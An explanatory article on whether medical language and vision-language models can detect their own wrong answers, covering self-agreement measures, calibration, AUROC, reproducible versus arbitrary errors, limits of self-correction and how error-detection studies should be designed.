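# Whether a medical AI model can tell when its own answer is wrong: error detection and self-agreement

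## What self-agreement and error detection are, and how each is measured

Many medical AI systems are language models, which read and write text, or vision-language models, which also take in images such as X-rays and tissue slides. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that by early 2026 more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT health questions, and *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use language models. Some of the models' answers are wrong, and self-agreement and error detection both affect whether anyone will notice. Self-agreement means that a model gives the same answer, or a matching verdict, when someone asks again. Error detection means telling the model's wrong answers from its right ones. A model can agree with itself very often and still detect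 very few of its errors, and the two properties require different measurements.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI outputs vary, go through the steps. From the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

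$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting the developer or user chooses. A procedure called the decoder picks one token and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next token.

In the tutorial's worked example, four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the top token has a probability of 0.637. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises that probability to 0.869, and raising the temperature to 2 lowers it to 0.453. Suppose the four tokens were the first words of four diagnoses. A greedy decoder always takes the most probable token, so it would produce the first diagnosis every time. A sampling decoder draws at random according to the probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 it would produce one of the other three in about 36 runs out of 100. Every later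 token depends on the earlier ones, so one different draw near the start can lead to a different answer.

In a vision-language model, an image encoder first converts the picture into numerical features, and another component projects these into the language model's input space, as *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) explains. In MedGemma, an open medical model from Google, one image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 256 image tokens, according to *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025). Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version that takes in a CT scan as a stack of up to 85 slices, or 21,760 tokens. The model then scores and picks words as it would for a text question. A small finding that the encoder blurs is likely to stay blurred on every run, because sampling happens only when the model picks words.

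Google tested MedGemma 1.5 with the temperature set to zero, which switches to greedy decoding. The same prompt can still produce different text at this setting. Servers handle requests in batches, and the shape of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that rounding varies slightly with this order, so two nearly tied tokens can change places. Apart from these flips, runs at temperature zero agree mostly because of the setting, so their agreement is weak evidence of how well the model understands the question.

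### Three forms of self-agreement

The literature usually calls self-agreement "self-consistency". The term first referred to a way of getting better answers by sampling several chains of reasoning and keeping the most frequent result. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) uses the same repeated sampling to measure how stable the answers are. This section is about that measurement, which takes three forms.

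The most direct measure of self-agreement is how closely a model's answers match when it is given the same prompt repeatedly. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, ran 518 US medical licensing questions and 90 rare-disease cases 100 times for each prompt and model, at a temperature of 0.5. They converted each response into a vector representing its meaning and averaged the similarity over all pairs. When answers fall into a few categories, researchers can simply count changes. *ALLMTS* (2026), a study of systems that sort patients by urgency, reports a flip rate, the fraction of cases whose answer changed at least once over ten runs. A model with web search had a flip rate of 0.26, or 13 of 50 cases.

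Researchers can also ask the same question in different wordings. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, wrote each exam question in five styles: the original, a formal clinical version, plain everyday language, a version that told the model to respond as a practising physician, and the bare question with its options. The score is the share of the five responses that match the majority answer. If a model responds A, B, B, B, A, the majority answer is B and the score is 3/5, or 0.6. Hariprasad set the temperature to zero so that differences would come from the wording. Shyr and colleagues' related measure, reproducibility, compares responses across five prompts that ask for different styles of diagnostic reasoning.

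The remaining form compares an answer with the model's later verdict on it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ask a model to produce something with a stated property and then ask the same model whether the product has that property. In one of their tests the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct option, and then has to answer the rewritten question. The consistency rate is the share of trials in which the two outputs match. Since a yes-or-no verdict would match half the time by luck, they also report an adjusted score:

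$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{consistency rate} - \text{chance rate}}{1 - \text{chance rate}}$$

A rate of 80% on a yes-or-no test therefore becomes 0.6. In the simplest clinical case, a model names a diagnosis and later judges whether that diagnosis is correct. It agrees with itself if it answers yes.

None of these measures needs a reference answer, the answer a study treats as correct, so a hospital could compute all of them cheaply on cases that nobody has solved yet. But a model can get a perfect score however many of its answers are wrong. In Hariprasad's study, a small model, Gemma 2, gave the same wrong answer under all five wordings on 77 of 200 licensing-exam questions. Each of those questions scores 1.0 for agreement, and the mistakes can be found only by checking the answers against the exam key. These errors are reproducible, unlike arbitrary errors, which change when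 someone asks again.

### Error detection and the reference answer

Measuring error detection requires a reference answer that the detector must not see. The detector can be the model itself, a second model, or a number such as the share of repeated samples that agree. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, a vision-language model answers a question about a medical image, and the researchers label the answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference. The same model, now acting as the detector, receives the image, the question and the unchanged answer in a fresh context, and accepts or rejects the answer. The researchers then compare its verdicts with the labels.

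Error detection uses the same kind of verifier verdict as the third form of self-agreement, but compares it with the reference instead of the model's own earlier answer. A verifier that accepts every answer would therefore score perfectly on self-agreement and catch no errors.

Measures of error detection depend heavily on what a study counts as wrong. The simplest standard is an exam key, as in MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. Even with a key, grading can be inaccurate. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that early versions of the grader for *Medmarks*, their suite of 30 medical benchmarks, marked correct choices as wrong because the model had ignored the formatting instructions. They rewrote the grader to accept the option letter, the text of the option, or both. For open-ended questions, they use other language models to compare the response with a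 reference answer.

Answer keys can also be wrong. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited MedCalc-Bench, a test in which models compute medical risk scores from patient notes. They judged at least 27% of its test labels likely wrong or impossible to compute from the notes, and found that the original labels understated leading models' accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. Wrong labels also distort measurements of error detection, because a verifier that correctly accepts a right answer is scored as wrong when the label marks that answer as an error.

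A confirmed diagnosis is a firmer standard where one exists. The rare-disease cases in the study by Shyr and colleagues came from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health, and many of the patients had gone through specialist assessments and genetic sequencing without getting an explanation. A final diagnosis in such a case may arrive late, and although it establishes what the patient had, it doesn't show what the doctor should have done at the time.

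Researchers generally use expert panels to judge answers to questions about management. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark from 100 real consultations between physicians and specialists, and had 29 board-certified physicians rate 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. An answer can fail by commission, recommending something inappropriate, or by omission, leaving out something the patient needs. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors across the AI systems they tested. A model that checks its own work only for false statements could miss these errors, because a plan that names a suitable antibiotic but omits the urgent scan may contain no false statement.

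Experts also disagree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 physician judgments from HealthBench, a dataset of graded medical conversations, and found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and divided over those in the middle. The paper also cites a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists likewise had less concordance on borderline abnormalities (48%) than overall (75.3%). Wu and colleagues found much closer agreement, with expert ratings within two points of each other for 95.5% of the actions that counted as appropriate or inappropriate. Still, where a panel is divided, some of a detector's apparent mistakes will be judgments that another panel would have agreed with.

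### The measures, worked by hand

The table below shows ten invented answers, six right and four wrong according to the reference. It also lists a verifier's verdict on each answer and the model's stated confidence, which is the number the model gives when asked how sure it is.

| Answer | Against the reference | Verifier's verdict | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Accept | 90% |
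| 2 | Right | Accept | 90% |
| 3 | Right | Accept | 90% |
| 4 | Right | Accept | 90% |
| 5 | Right | Accept | 70% |
| 6 | Right | Reject | 50% |
| 7 | Wrong | Accept | 90% |
| 8 | Wrong | Accept | 70% |
| 9 | Wrong | Accept | 70% |
| 10 | Wrong | Reject | 50% |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier passes as correct. The verifier accepts three of the four wrong answers, so the rate is 75%. The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that the verifier marks as wrong. It rejects one in six, or about 17%.

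Overall, the verifier gives the correct verdict on six answers out of ten. That sounds better than a coin flip, but a verifier that accepted everything would also be correct on six, because six of the answers happen to be right. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. It is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{5}{6} + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) \approx 54\%$$

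A verifier that accepts every answer scores ½(1 + 0), or 50%, which is chance. The verifier in the table is therefore only a little better than no verifier.

Stated confidence is a graded score, so it needs a different measure. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) puts it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer, bet that the right one carries more confidence, and AUROC is how often the bet wins. The table has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 13 of them, the two tie in 7, and the wrong answer is ahead in 4. With ties counting as half,

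$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{13 + 3.5}{24} \approx 0.69$$

where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The calculation works for any score. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) applies it to agreement across repeated samples, and in this way self-agreement becomes a candidate for detecting errors. The agreement score itself costs no reference answers. Finding out whether it separates right from wrong does.

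Expected calibration error, or ECE, asks whether the confidence numbers match reality. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. In the table, five answers have 90% confidence and four of them are right, a gap of 10 points. Three answers have 70% confidence and one is right, a gap of about 37 points. Two have 50% confidence and one is right, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.367 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16. Confidence values in real data are more scattered, and the result depends partly on where the researcher draws the bins.

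### Why calibration is not error detection

A model that answers 100 clinical questions, gets 90 right, and states 90% confidence on every one has a perfect ECE of 0, because all the answers fall into a single bin where confidence and accuracy are both 90%. But its stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. There are 90 × 10 = 900 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. A clinic that withheld answers below 90% confidence would let all ten errors through, and any higher cut-off would withhold all 100 answers.

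*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same degenerate case, and milder versions occur in practice. In the experiments of *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), some methods lowered ECE by reducing confidence across all questions, which brought confidence closer to the model's average accuracy, but their AUROC remained unsatisfactory.

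Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, the degree to which a score separates right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time, and credits calibration with flagging the errors of the better-calibrated one. But by the paper's own definition, a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its scores can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores the actual confidence values. That is a fair objection for a clinician who reads "90%" and has to decide whether to act, but finding wrong answers depends first on how well the scores rank them. Developers can often correct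 a skewed scale afterwards using cases with known answers, but they can't recover a ranking from a score that is the same for every answer.

Poorly calibrated confidence scores can still separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the same model's stated confidence was 20% on each of its 90 right answers and 10% on each of its 10 wrong ones. Its ECE would be 0.73, which is very poor, but a cut-off at 15% would flag every error and no right answers.

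## Why a repeated answer may still be wrong

A model can give the same wrong diagnosis every time it is asked, yet a clinician who sees the same answer five times will probably trust it more. Hariprasad imagines a physician who gets pulmonary embolism under every wording of the question and takes the repetition for confidence, when the patient actually has pneumonia. Five runs of one model are more like one witness telling a story five times than five separate witnesses, because the runs share the same training data and learned parameters, and usually the same prompt. Agreement among five human witnesses is often good evidence because people who stood in different places are unlikely to make the same mistake.

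### The argument from agreement to correctness

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023), which introduced a way to spot false statements by sampling, gives the reasoning for trusting a repeated answer. Repeated samples tend to state the same fact if the model learned it in training, and to diverge and contradict each other if it didn't. An answer that stays the same therefore probably reflects knowledge, in the limited sense that training has left the right answer available to the model.

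The best evidence for the argument comes from arithmetic. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), taking the most frequent answer from many chains of reasoning raised the accuracy of larger models such as GPT-3 by 12 to 18 percentage points on sets of mathematical word problems. Wrong chains rarely agree on an answer because an arithmetic error can lead to almost any number, while correct chains all end at the same one. The result shows that the most frequent answer is more likely to be right than a single sampled answer, but how far to trust a particular answer because it is frequent depends on whether wrong answers differ from one another.

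Clinical exam questions usually have only four or five options, which limits how much a model's repeated answers can vary. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, points out that with four options the agreement score stays near a quarter even if the model picks at random. Ding also shuffled the options and found that part of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list.

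A model that has learned the right answer tends to repeat it, but not always. *SAC3* (2023) describes a case in which ChatGPT's original answer was right but several samples at a higher temperature were wrong. In *HACK* (2025), the researchers first confirmed that a model consistently answered a direct question correctly, then looked for prompts with the same meaning that made it answer wrongly. Someone may notice failures like these because the answers differ. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports a more troublesome pattern: models that had the right answer available gave a wrong one with high certainty, and repeated the same wrong answer in different settings.

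### Arbitrary and reproducible errors

The larger weakness is the assumption that a model that lacks the right answer will give different answers when asked repeatedly. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example where the assumption holds. The researchers asked a model for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug that acts on a mutant form of a protein called KRAS. The model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, a different mutation at the same position. The instructions were identical each time, so the answers differed only because of random sampling. The researchers call this kind of arbitrary error a confabulation.

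Farquhar and colleagues distinguish errors that a model makes consistently from errors that vary between repeated answers. The two can look the same to a reader but have different causes. A model may be consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception, its reasoning fails systematically, or training rewarded a false output. Their method, semantic entropy, measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. They state that it "does not guarantee factuality" because it can't help with systematic errors.

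Repetition measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are, and they can be concentrated on a false answer as easily as on a true one. If a model divides its probability evenly between G12C and G12D, ten independent runs will all match only about once in 500 attempts. If training has instead put 99% of the probability on a wrong answer, all ten runs will return that answer about 90% of the time.

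In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a "self-consistent error" if the model's greedy answer and 15 more samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all mean the same thing. The label depends partly on these settings. An error that appears in all 15 samples might not appear in every sample at a higher temperature or over 100 draws, so researchers draw the line between arbitrary and reproducible errors where it is convenient. Tan and colleagues say that the causes need more investigation, and suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training as candidates.

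Outdated medical rules are a likely source of repeated errors, because a model would be expected to repeat an old rule that appears in years of web pages. In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested 28 models, including several of the strongest available in late 2026, on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules. One question concerned a vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults that had recently changed. All 28 models got it wrong when answering from memory, and 25 of them gave the earlier Australian rule. In an earlier run with ten models, Epstein could trace the origin of 153 wrong answers. About 66% were superseded Australian rules, 22% were rules from another country, and 12% matched no rule. Another 418 wrong answers could not be classified, so these shares are rough.

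Systematic reasoning errors can have the same effect. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) describes a patient who has been in hospital for a week after a stroke and develops a fever, a cough with pus, and a new opaque patch on the lung. In all eight samples, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, the usual cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital. The reference answer was *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of pneumonia caught in hospital. One of the eight explanations ruled out tuberculosis and another bacterium, but none considered the week in hospital. Repeating the question did not reveal the error because every run started from the same assumption.

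Models may repeat an answer that is marked wrong only because the question or its reference answer is faulty. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve models in its comparison got wrong, and reproduces three of them. One refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't contain. In another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, while the answer key listed the pulse check, and two of the options were cut short. In the third, a typing error had garbled the keyed option. No clinician has reviewed the 107 questions, so nobody knows how many are defective. Epstein confirmed a faulty key for a question about preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. The key came from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had changed in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current answer, and the benchmark marked them wrong until Epstein corrected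 the key.

### How much agreement should raise confidence

Since right and wrong answers can both repeat, the useful quantity is how much more often the right ones do. Bayes' theorem gives the effect on the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{agree})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{agree}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

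In words, the odds of being right after agreement equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the two repetition rates.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 clinical questions and gets 850 right. A hospital asks each question several more times and finds full agreement on 94% of the right answers (799) and 60% of the wrong ones (90). Of the 889 answers with full agreement, 799 are right, so full agreement raises the probability that an answer is right from 85% to about 90%.

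The model gives the same answer every time on 799 of the 850 questions it gets right and 90 of the 150 it gets wrong, so about 90% of its fully repeated answers (799 of 889) are right. Full agreement therefore raises the chance that an answer is right only from 85% to 90%, and relying on it would miss most of the errors.

The table keeps the 850 right answers and their 94% repetition rate, and changes only how often the wrong answers repeat.

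| Wrong answers with full agreement | Errors that pass, out of 150 | Chance of being right after full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 98% |
| 30% | 45 | 95% |
| 60% | 90 | 90% |
| 94% | 141 | 85% |

In the last row, wrong answers repeat as often as right ones, so the ratio is 1 and agreement does not change the chance that the answer is right.

Real models come close to this. In Hariprasad's study, Gemma 2 repeated 77 of its 120 wrong answers (about 64%) and 50 of its 80 right answers (62.5%) under all five wordings. Someone who trusted only the fully repeated answers would have been right 39% of the time, compared with 40% for all answers.

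Ding's audit found a similar, slightly better result for a larger model on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, got 48% of the questions right by majority vote and 52% right when at least 80% of its 50 samples agreed, a ratio of about 1.2. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did better when it reasoned step by step, with 58% right overall and 72% right at high agreement, a ratio of about 1.9. Ding suggests that the later stages of training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be correct, but didn't test this explanation. These were not clinical questions, and the models are no longer among the strongest, but the results show that the ratio differs between models and has to be measured for each one.

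The chance that a repeated answer is right also depends on how often the model is right overall. If a model gets only 30% of a set of hard questions right, the ratio of 1.57 raises the chance of being right after agreement to just 40%. Wang and colleagues found that when all eight samples agreed at once, which would look the same to a user on any question, 13.4% of the answers were wrong on MedQA and 79.0% were wrong on a set of expert-level medical questions.

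### Why disagreement does not prove error

In the example of 1,000 questions, the model's repeated answers do not all match on 111. The model gets 60 of these questions wrong and 51 right, so a hospital that treated every disagreement as a mistake would be wrong about almost half of them.

Many clinical questions have more than one acceptable answer, and this can be the main reason a model's answers to them vary. For a simple bladder infection in a woman who isn't pregnant, nitrofurantoin and fosfomycin are both standard choices, so a model that names one drug today and the other tomorrow may be right both times. The same can happen with the order of two equally urgent tests, or with two reasonable intervals for a follow-up scan.

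Answers can also differ in detail without conflicting. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. Some samples gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others gave only the year. Their method treated these as different meanings and flagged the answer as a likely confabulation, although the reference answer was 1998. "Start a beta blocker" and "start bisoprolol 2.5 mg daily" could cause the same false alarm, since bisoprolol is a beta blocker.

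When the evidence doesn't settle a question, a definite answer is wrong even if the model repeats it every time. Epstein included five immunisation questions on which the Australian guideline gives no directive, so the correct response is to say that the evidence is insufficient. The models gave a directive anyway in 115 of 140 answers (82%). A model that gave the same directive every time would look reliable on these questions, although one that wavered would better reflect the evidence. *SAC3* calls self-consistency "neither necessary nor sufficient" for establishing that a statement is true.

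### Could a model see an error that it has just made?

If repetition can't identify wrong answers, asking the model to check its own work may not either. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ask why a model that can correct itself wouldn't give the right answer in the first place. They suggest that the first response from a well-trained model with a good prompt should already be the best it can give under that prompt and decoding method. Asking it to review the answer adds words to the prompt but no information about the problem, and may lead it away from a good answer.

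The argument is a useful correction to the idea that rechecking an answer always helps. But it has gaps as a proof that models can't detect their errors, and how much those gaps matter depends on the kind of clinical question.

#### The first answer may be a slip

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) replies to Huang and colleagues that models sometimes answer wrongly despite having the correct knowledge, so their first attempts understate what they can do. The sotorasib question is a clear example, because the model that answered G12D on one run could also have answered G12C, and a second look might find it. A model could also plausibly slip by confusing two drugs with similar names or dropping a digit in a long dose calculation.

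Asking a model the same question again tends to expose arbitrary errors. It is much less likely to expose reproducible errors, because a new attempt under similar conditions returns the same answer. Rewording the question may help in the cases *HACK* describes, where the model has the relevant knowledge but a particular phrasing leads it to a wrong answer. Jin and colleagues tested how often a new attempt helps with medical images. They took answers known to be wrong and had the same model solve each problem again without seeing its earlier answer. In 79.0% of cases the new answer was identical to the original error or compatible with it, so most of these errors were not arbitrary.

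Slips may also make up a smaller share of errors as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) hypothesizes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist self-correction, while weaker models make shallow errors that are easy to fix. This would make sense if training removes careless mistakes first and leaves the errors that come from false or missing knowledge.

#### Checking may be easier than answering

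Finding a whole number that solves x³ − 5x² − 11x − 21 = 0 takes some searching, but you can check that 7 works in one line: 343 − 245 − 77 − 21 = 0. Someone who couldn't find the solution can still confirm it, and can reject 6 just as quickly. For problems like this, being able to recognize an error doesn't imply being able to avoid it.

Rejecting an answer is also easier than replacing it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* separates self-correction into detecting an error, locating it, and fixing it. Huang and colleagues' argument applies most strongly to the last of these. A model might recognise that a proposed diagnosis can't explain a patient's low sodium without knowing what does. That would be enough for a hospital, because a doctor could take over.

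Some clinical answers are easier to check than to produce. A treatment plan that includes amoxicillin is wrong if the notes record a penicillin allergy. Checking for this error means comparing two items, whereas writing the plan meant weighing the whole case. A verifier can also check a risk score by looking up each input in the notes and adding up the points. Both answers contain definite claims that the record can contradict.

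Diagnosis rarely offers such a clear test. *Streptococcus pneumoniae* fits a fever, a cough and a patch on the lung, so checking the answer against the symptoms would not have revealed the error. The error appears only when someone compares how well *S. pneumoniae* and *Staphylococcus aureus* fit a patient who has spent a week in hospital. Checking the answer therefore takes most of the reasoning needed to make the diagnosis. Omissions are even harder to catch, because the verifier has to work out independently what the patient needs.

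When a model reads an image, checking the answer may be no easier than producing it. Jin and colleagues contrast this with solving an equation, where anyone can test a proposed solution by substituting the number. A proposed reading of an X-ray is only a hypothesis and comes with no such test. To check its own report of no collapsed lung, a model must search again for the same faint line at the edge of the lung, this time with a plausible answer already given. If the image encoder blurred that line the first time, it will probably blur it again.

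Asking the model a narrower question can restore part of the advantage. Jin and colleagues took answers that the verifier had accepted and had the model produce a rival answer without seeing the original. Where the two differed, they identified the smallest visible feature that would distinguish them. The model then looked for that feature without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned the observation into a verdict. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the verifier had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. The check partly separates wrong answers from right ones, but it missed about three-quarters of the errors. It also requires the rival answer to differ from the original, which often doesn't happen when an error is reproducible.

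#### A check may bring in new evidence

Huang and colleagues limit their argument to correction without outside information. A model that receives a guideline, a laboratory result or an earlier scan has more information than before, so it is unsurprising that it can then find a mistake it had missed. When Epstein supplied the text of the current rule for the vaccine question that all 28 models had got wrong, all 28 got it right. Of the replies, supplying outside information is the most promising for reproducible errors that come from old or missing facts. But the correction depends on the guideline as much as on the model, and a hospital can't assume that the model would have detected the error alone.

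Wang and colleagues tested whether the model changes its answer because of the evidence it is shown or only because it is challenged. They returned to the 746 MedQA questions on which all eight samples had agreed. Telling the model to re-examine its answer critically, without giving it any documents, did not change the majority answer to any question. Adding documents retrieved for other questions changed 1.0% of the wrong answers. Adding documents chosen as evidence against the model's answer changed 14.0% of the wrong answers and 4.2% of the right ones. In the pneumonia case, these documents led all eight samples to switch to *Staphylococcus aureus*. The documents for that case contained nothing unusual, and Wang and colleagues think they worked by drawing the model's attention back to the hospital stay, which was already in the question.

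Of the model's 746 answers, 100 were wrong and 646 were right. After seeing the documents, the model changed 14 of the wrong answers and about 27 of the right ones. A change of answer therefore raised the chance that the original was wrong from 13% to about 34%. However, most of the changed answers had been correct, and the model kept 86 of its 100 wrong answers.

The evidence also has to be correct. For the rheumatic fever question, the text that Epstein first supplied came from the same 2017 review as the faulty answer key. A model that had answered correctly from memory would have had to ignore that text to stay correct.

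## What a test of error detection has to rule out

A model that seems to catch its own mistakes may only be flagging difficult questions, regardless of how it answered them, or rejecting so many answers that some are bound to be wrong. A convincing test has to rule out these explanations and several others.

### The model's own errors, fixed before the check

Researchers can easily get wrong answers by inventing them, for example by pairing a case of appendicitis with a diagnosis of gout. But a model may reject such an answer only because it would never have produced it. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes the same risk for probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Invented answers are often improbable under the model, so a probe may learn how probable an answer is instead of whether it is right. The errors that reach a clinic are answers that were probable enough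 for the model to give, so a test should use errors of that kind.

The answer also has to stay fixed while the model checks it. If the model can revise it, a better final score might come from recognising the mistake or just from drawing a new answer. The check should start in a fresh context, because the earlier conversation may contain the model's argument for the answer. Jin and colleagues follow these rules and also keep the grading separate from the check. The language model that grades each answer against the reference is not given the verifier's verdict. A human expert agreed with the grading model on 98 of 100 sampled answers.

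### Catch rate, false alarms and the number of rejections

If 90% of a model's answers are right, a verifier that accepts everything gives the correct verdict 90% of the time. A study therefore needs to report both the false rejection rate and the catch rate, which is 100% minus the false acceptance rate. Neither is enough alone, because a verifier can reach a 100% catch rate by rejecting everything or a 0% false rejection rate by accepting everything.

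Two verifiers may also differ in how readily they reject answers, so a fair comparison makes both reject the same number. Suppose 25 of 500 answers are wrong. One verifier rejects 50 answers and catches 10 errors, while another rejects 200 and catches 15. The second has the higher catch rate, 60% against 40%. But rejecting 200 answers at random would catch 10 errors on average, and rejecting 50 at random would catch only two or three, so the first verifier is much better at picking out errors. On one dataset, Jin and colleagues overturned acceptances at random as often as their method did. This lowered balanced accuracy slightly, whereas their method had raised it.

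### A baseline that sees only the question

A detector can score well just by learning which questions are hard. On a medical exam, it might learn that the model gets long cases about rare diseases wrong more often than short questions about common drugs. It would then flag many errors without using the model's answer.

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how well a model's errors can be predicted from the question alone. They used a very small language model, with 22.7 million parameters, to turn each question into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier to predict from those numbers whether the much larger Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. Although the classifier was given neither Llama's answer nor its internal activity, its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of general-knowledge questions.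 It could use the question's subject, since a model may be strong in science and weak in history, and its format, since a yes-or-no question is easier to get right by luck.

On one of these sets, a probe that read Llama's internal activity reached 0.89, but the question-only baseline reached 0.83. When Seo and colleagues tested on subjects absent from training, the probe fell to 0.70 and the baseline to 0.58. The probe did detect something about the model, but much less than 0.89 suggests. A medical study could easily run the same baseline and should report how far its detector exceeds it.

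Two papers use stricter baselines. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) includes the wording and length of both question and answer, in case long answers are wrong more often. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) uses the internal activity of a different model reading the same question. Overall, the other model's activity predicted a model's correctness about as well as the model's own activity did, largely because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. When one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activity had a consistent advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none on mathematical ones.

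Flagging hard questions is still useful, because a hospital could send them to a specialist. But the hospital could flag them before the model answers, and a question would get the same flag whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

### A right and a wrong answer to the same question

The clearest way to separate wrong answers from hard questions is to compare answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. On the first question, nine answers are right, and all ten get a score of 1. On the second, only one is right, and all ten get a score of 0. Pooling the twenty answers gives 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 81 pairs and ties in 18. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Within either question, every pair is a tie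 and the AUROC is 0.5. The score separates the easy question from the hard one but can't identify which answers to either question are wrong.

Zhou and colleagues found a milder form of this in five models answering mathematics and science questions. They scored each answer by how strongly the model favoured its chosen words. For every model, every version of the score ranked questions by difficulty better than it ranked answers to the same question. For one model, the ranking of answers to the same question was close to chance.

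This test needs questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so it leaves out reproducible errors, where every answer is wrong in the same way, and this gap matters a great deal for medicine. To include these errors, researchers have to supply a right answer from another source, ideally rewritten to match the model's style and length so that the verifier can't use those as clues. They can also check whether the verifier accepts answers that contradict each other. When Jin and colleagues did this, a small vision-language model accepted both "yes" and "no" to the same question in 63 of 68 cases.

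### Reproducible errors and other models' errors

A single catch rate doesn't show which kinds of errors a detector misses. Suppose a detector catches 90% of arbitrary errors and 10% of reproducible ones. It would catch 74 of a model's 100 errors if 80 of them were arbitrary, but only 42 if 40 were arbitrary.

Tan and colleagues avoided this by building two test sets with equal numbers of errors, one containing only reproducible errors and the other only arbitrary ones. Semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on arbitrary errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on reproducible errors. The result on reproducible errors is poor partly because the researchers defined them by the same agreement that semantic entropy measures, but a pooled figure would have hidden it. They also found that larger models made fewer arbitrary errors but about as many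 reproducible ones, so a catch rate measured on an older, smaller model may overstate the rate for its successor.

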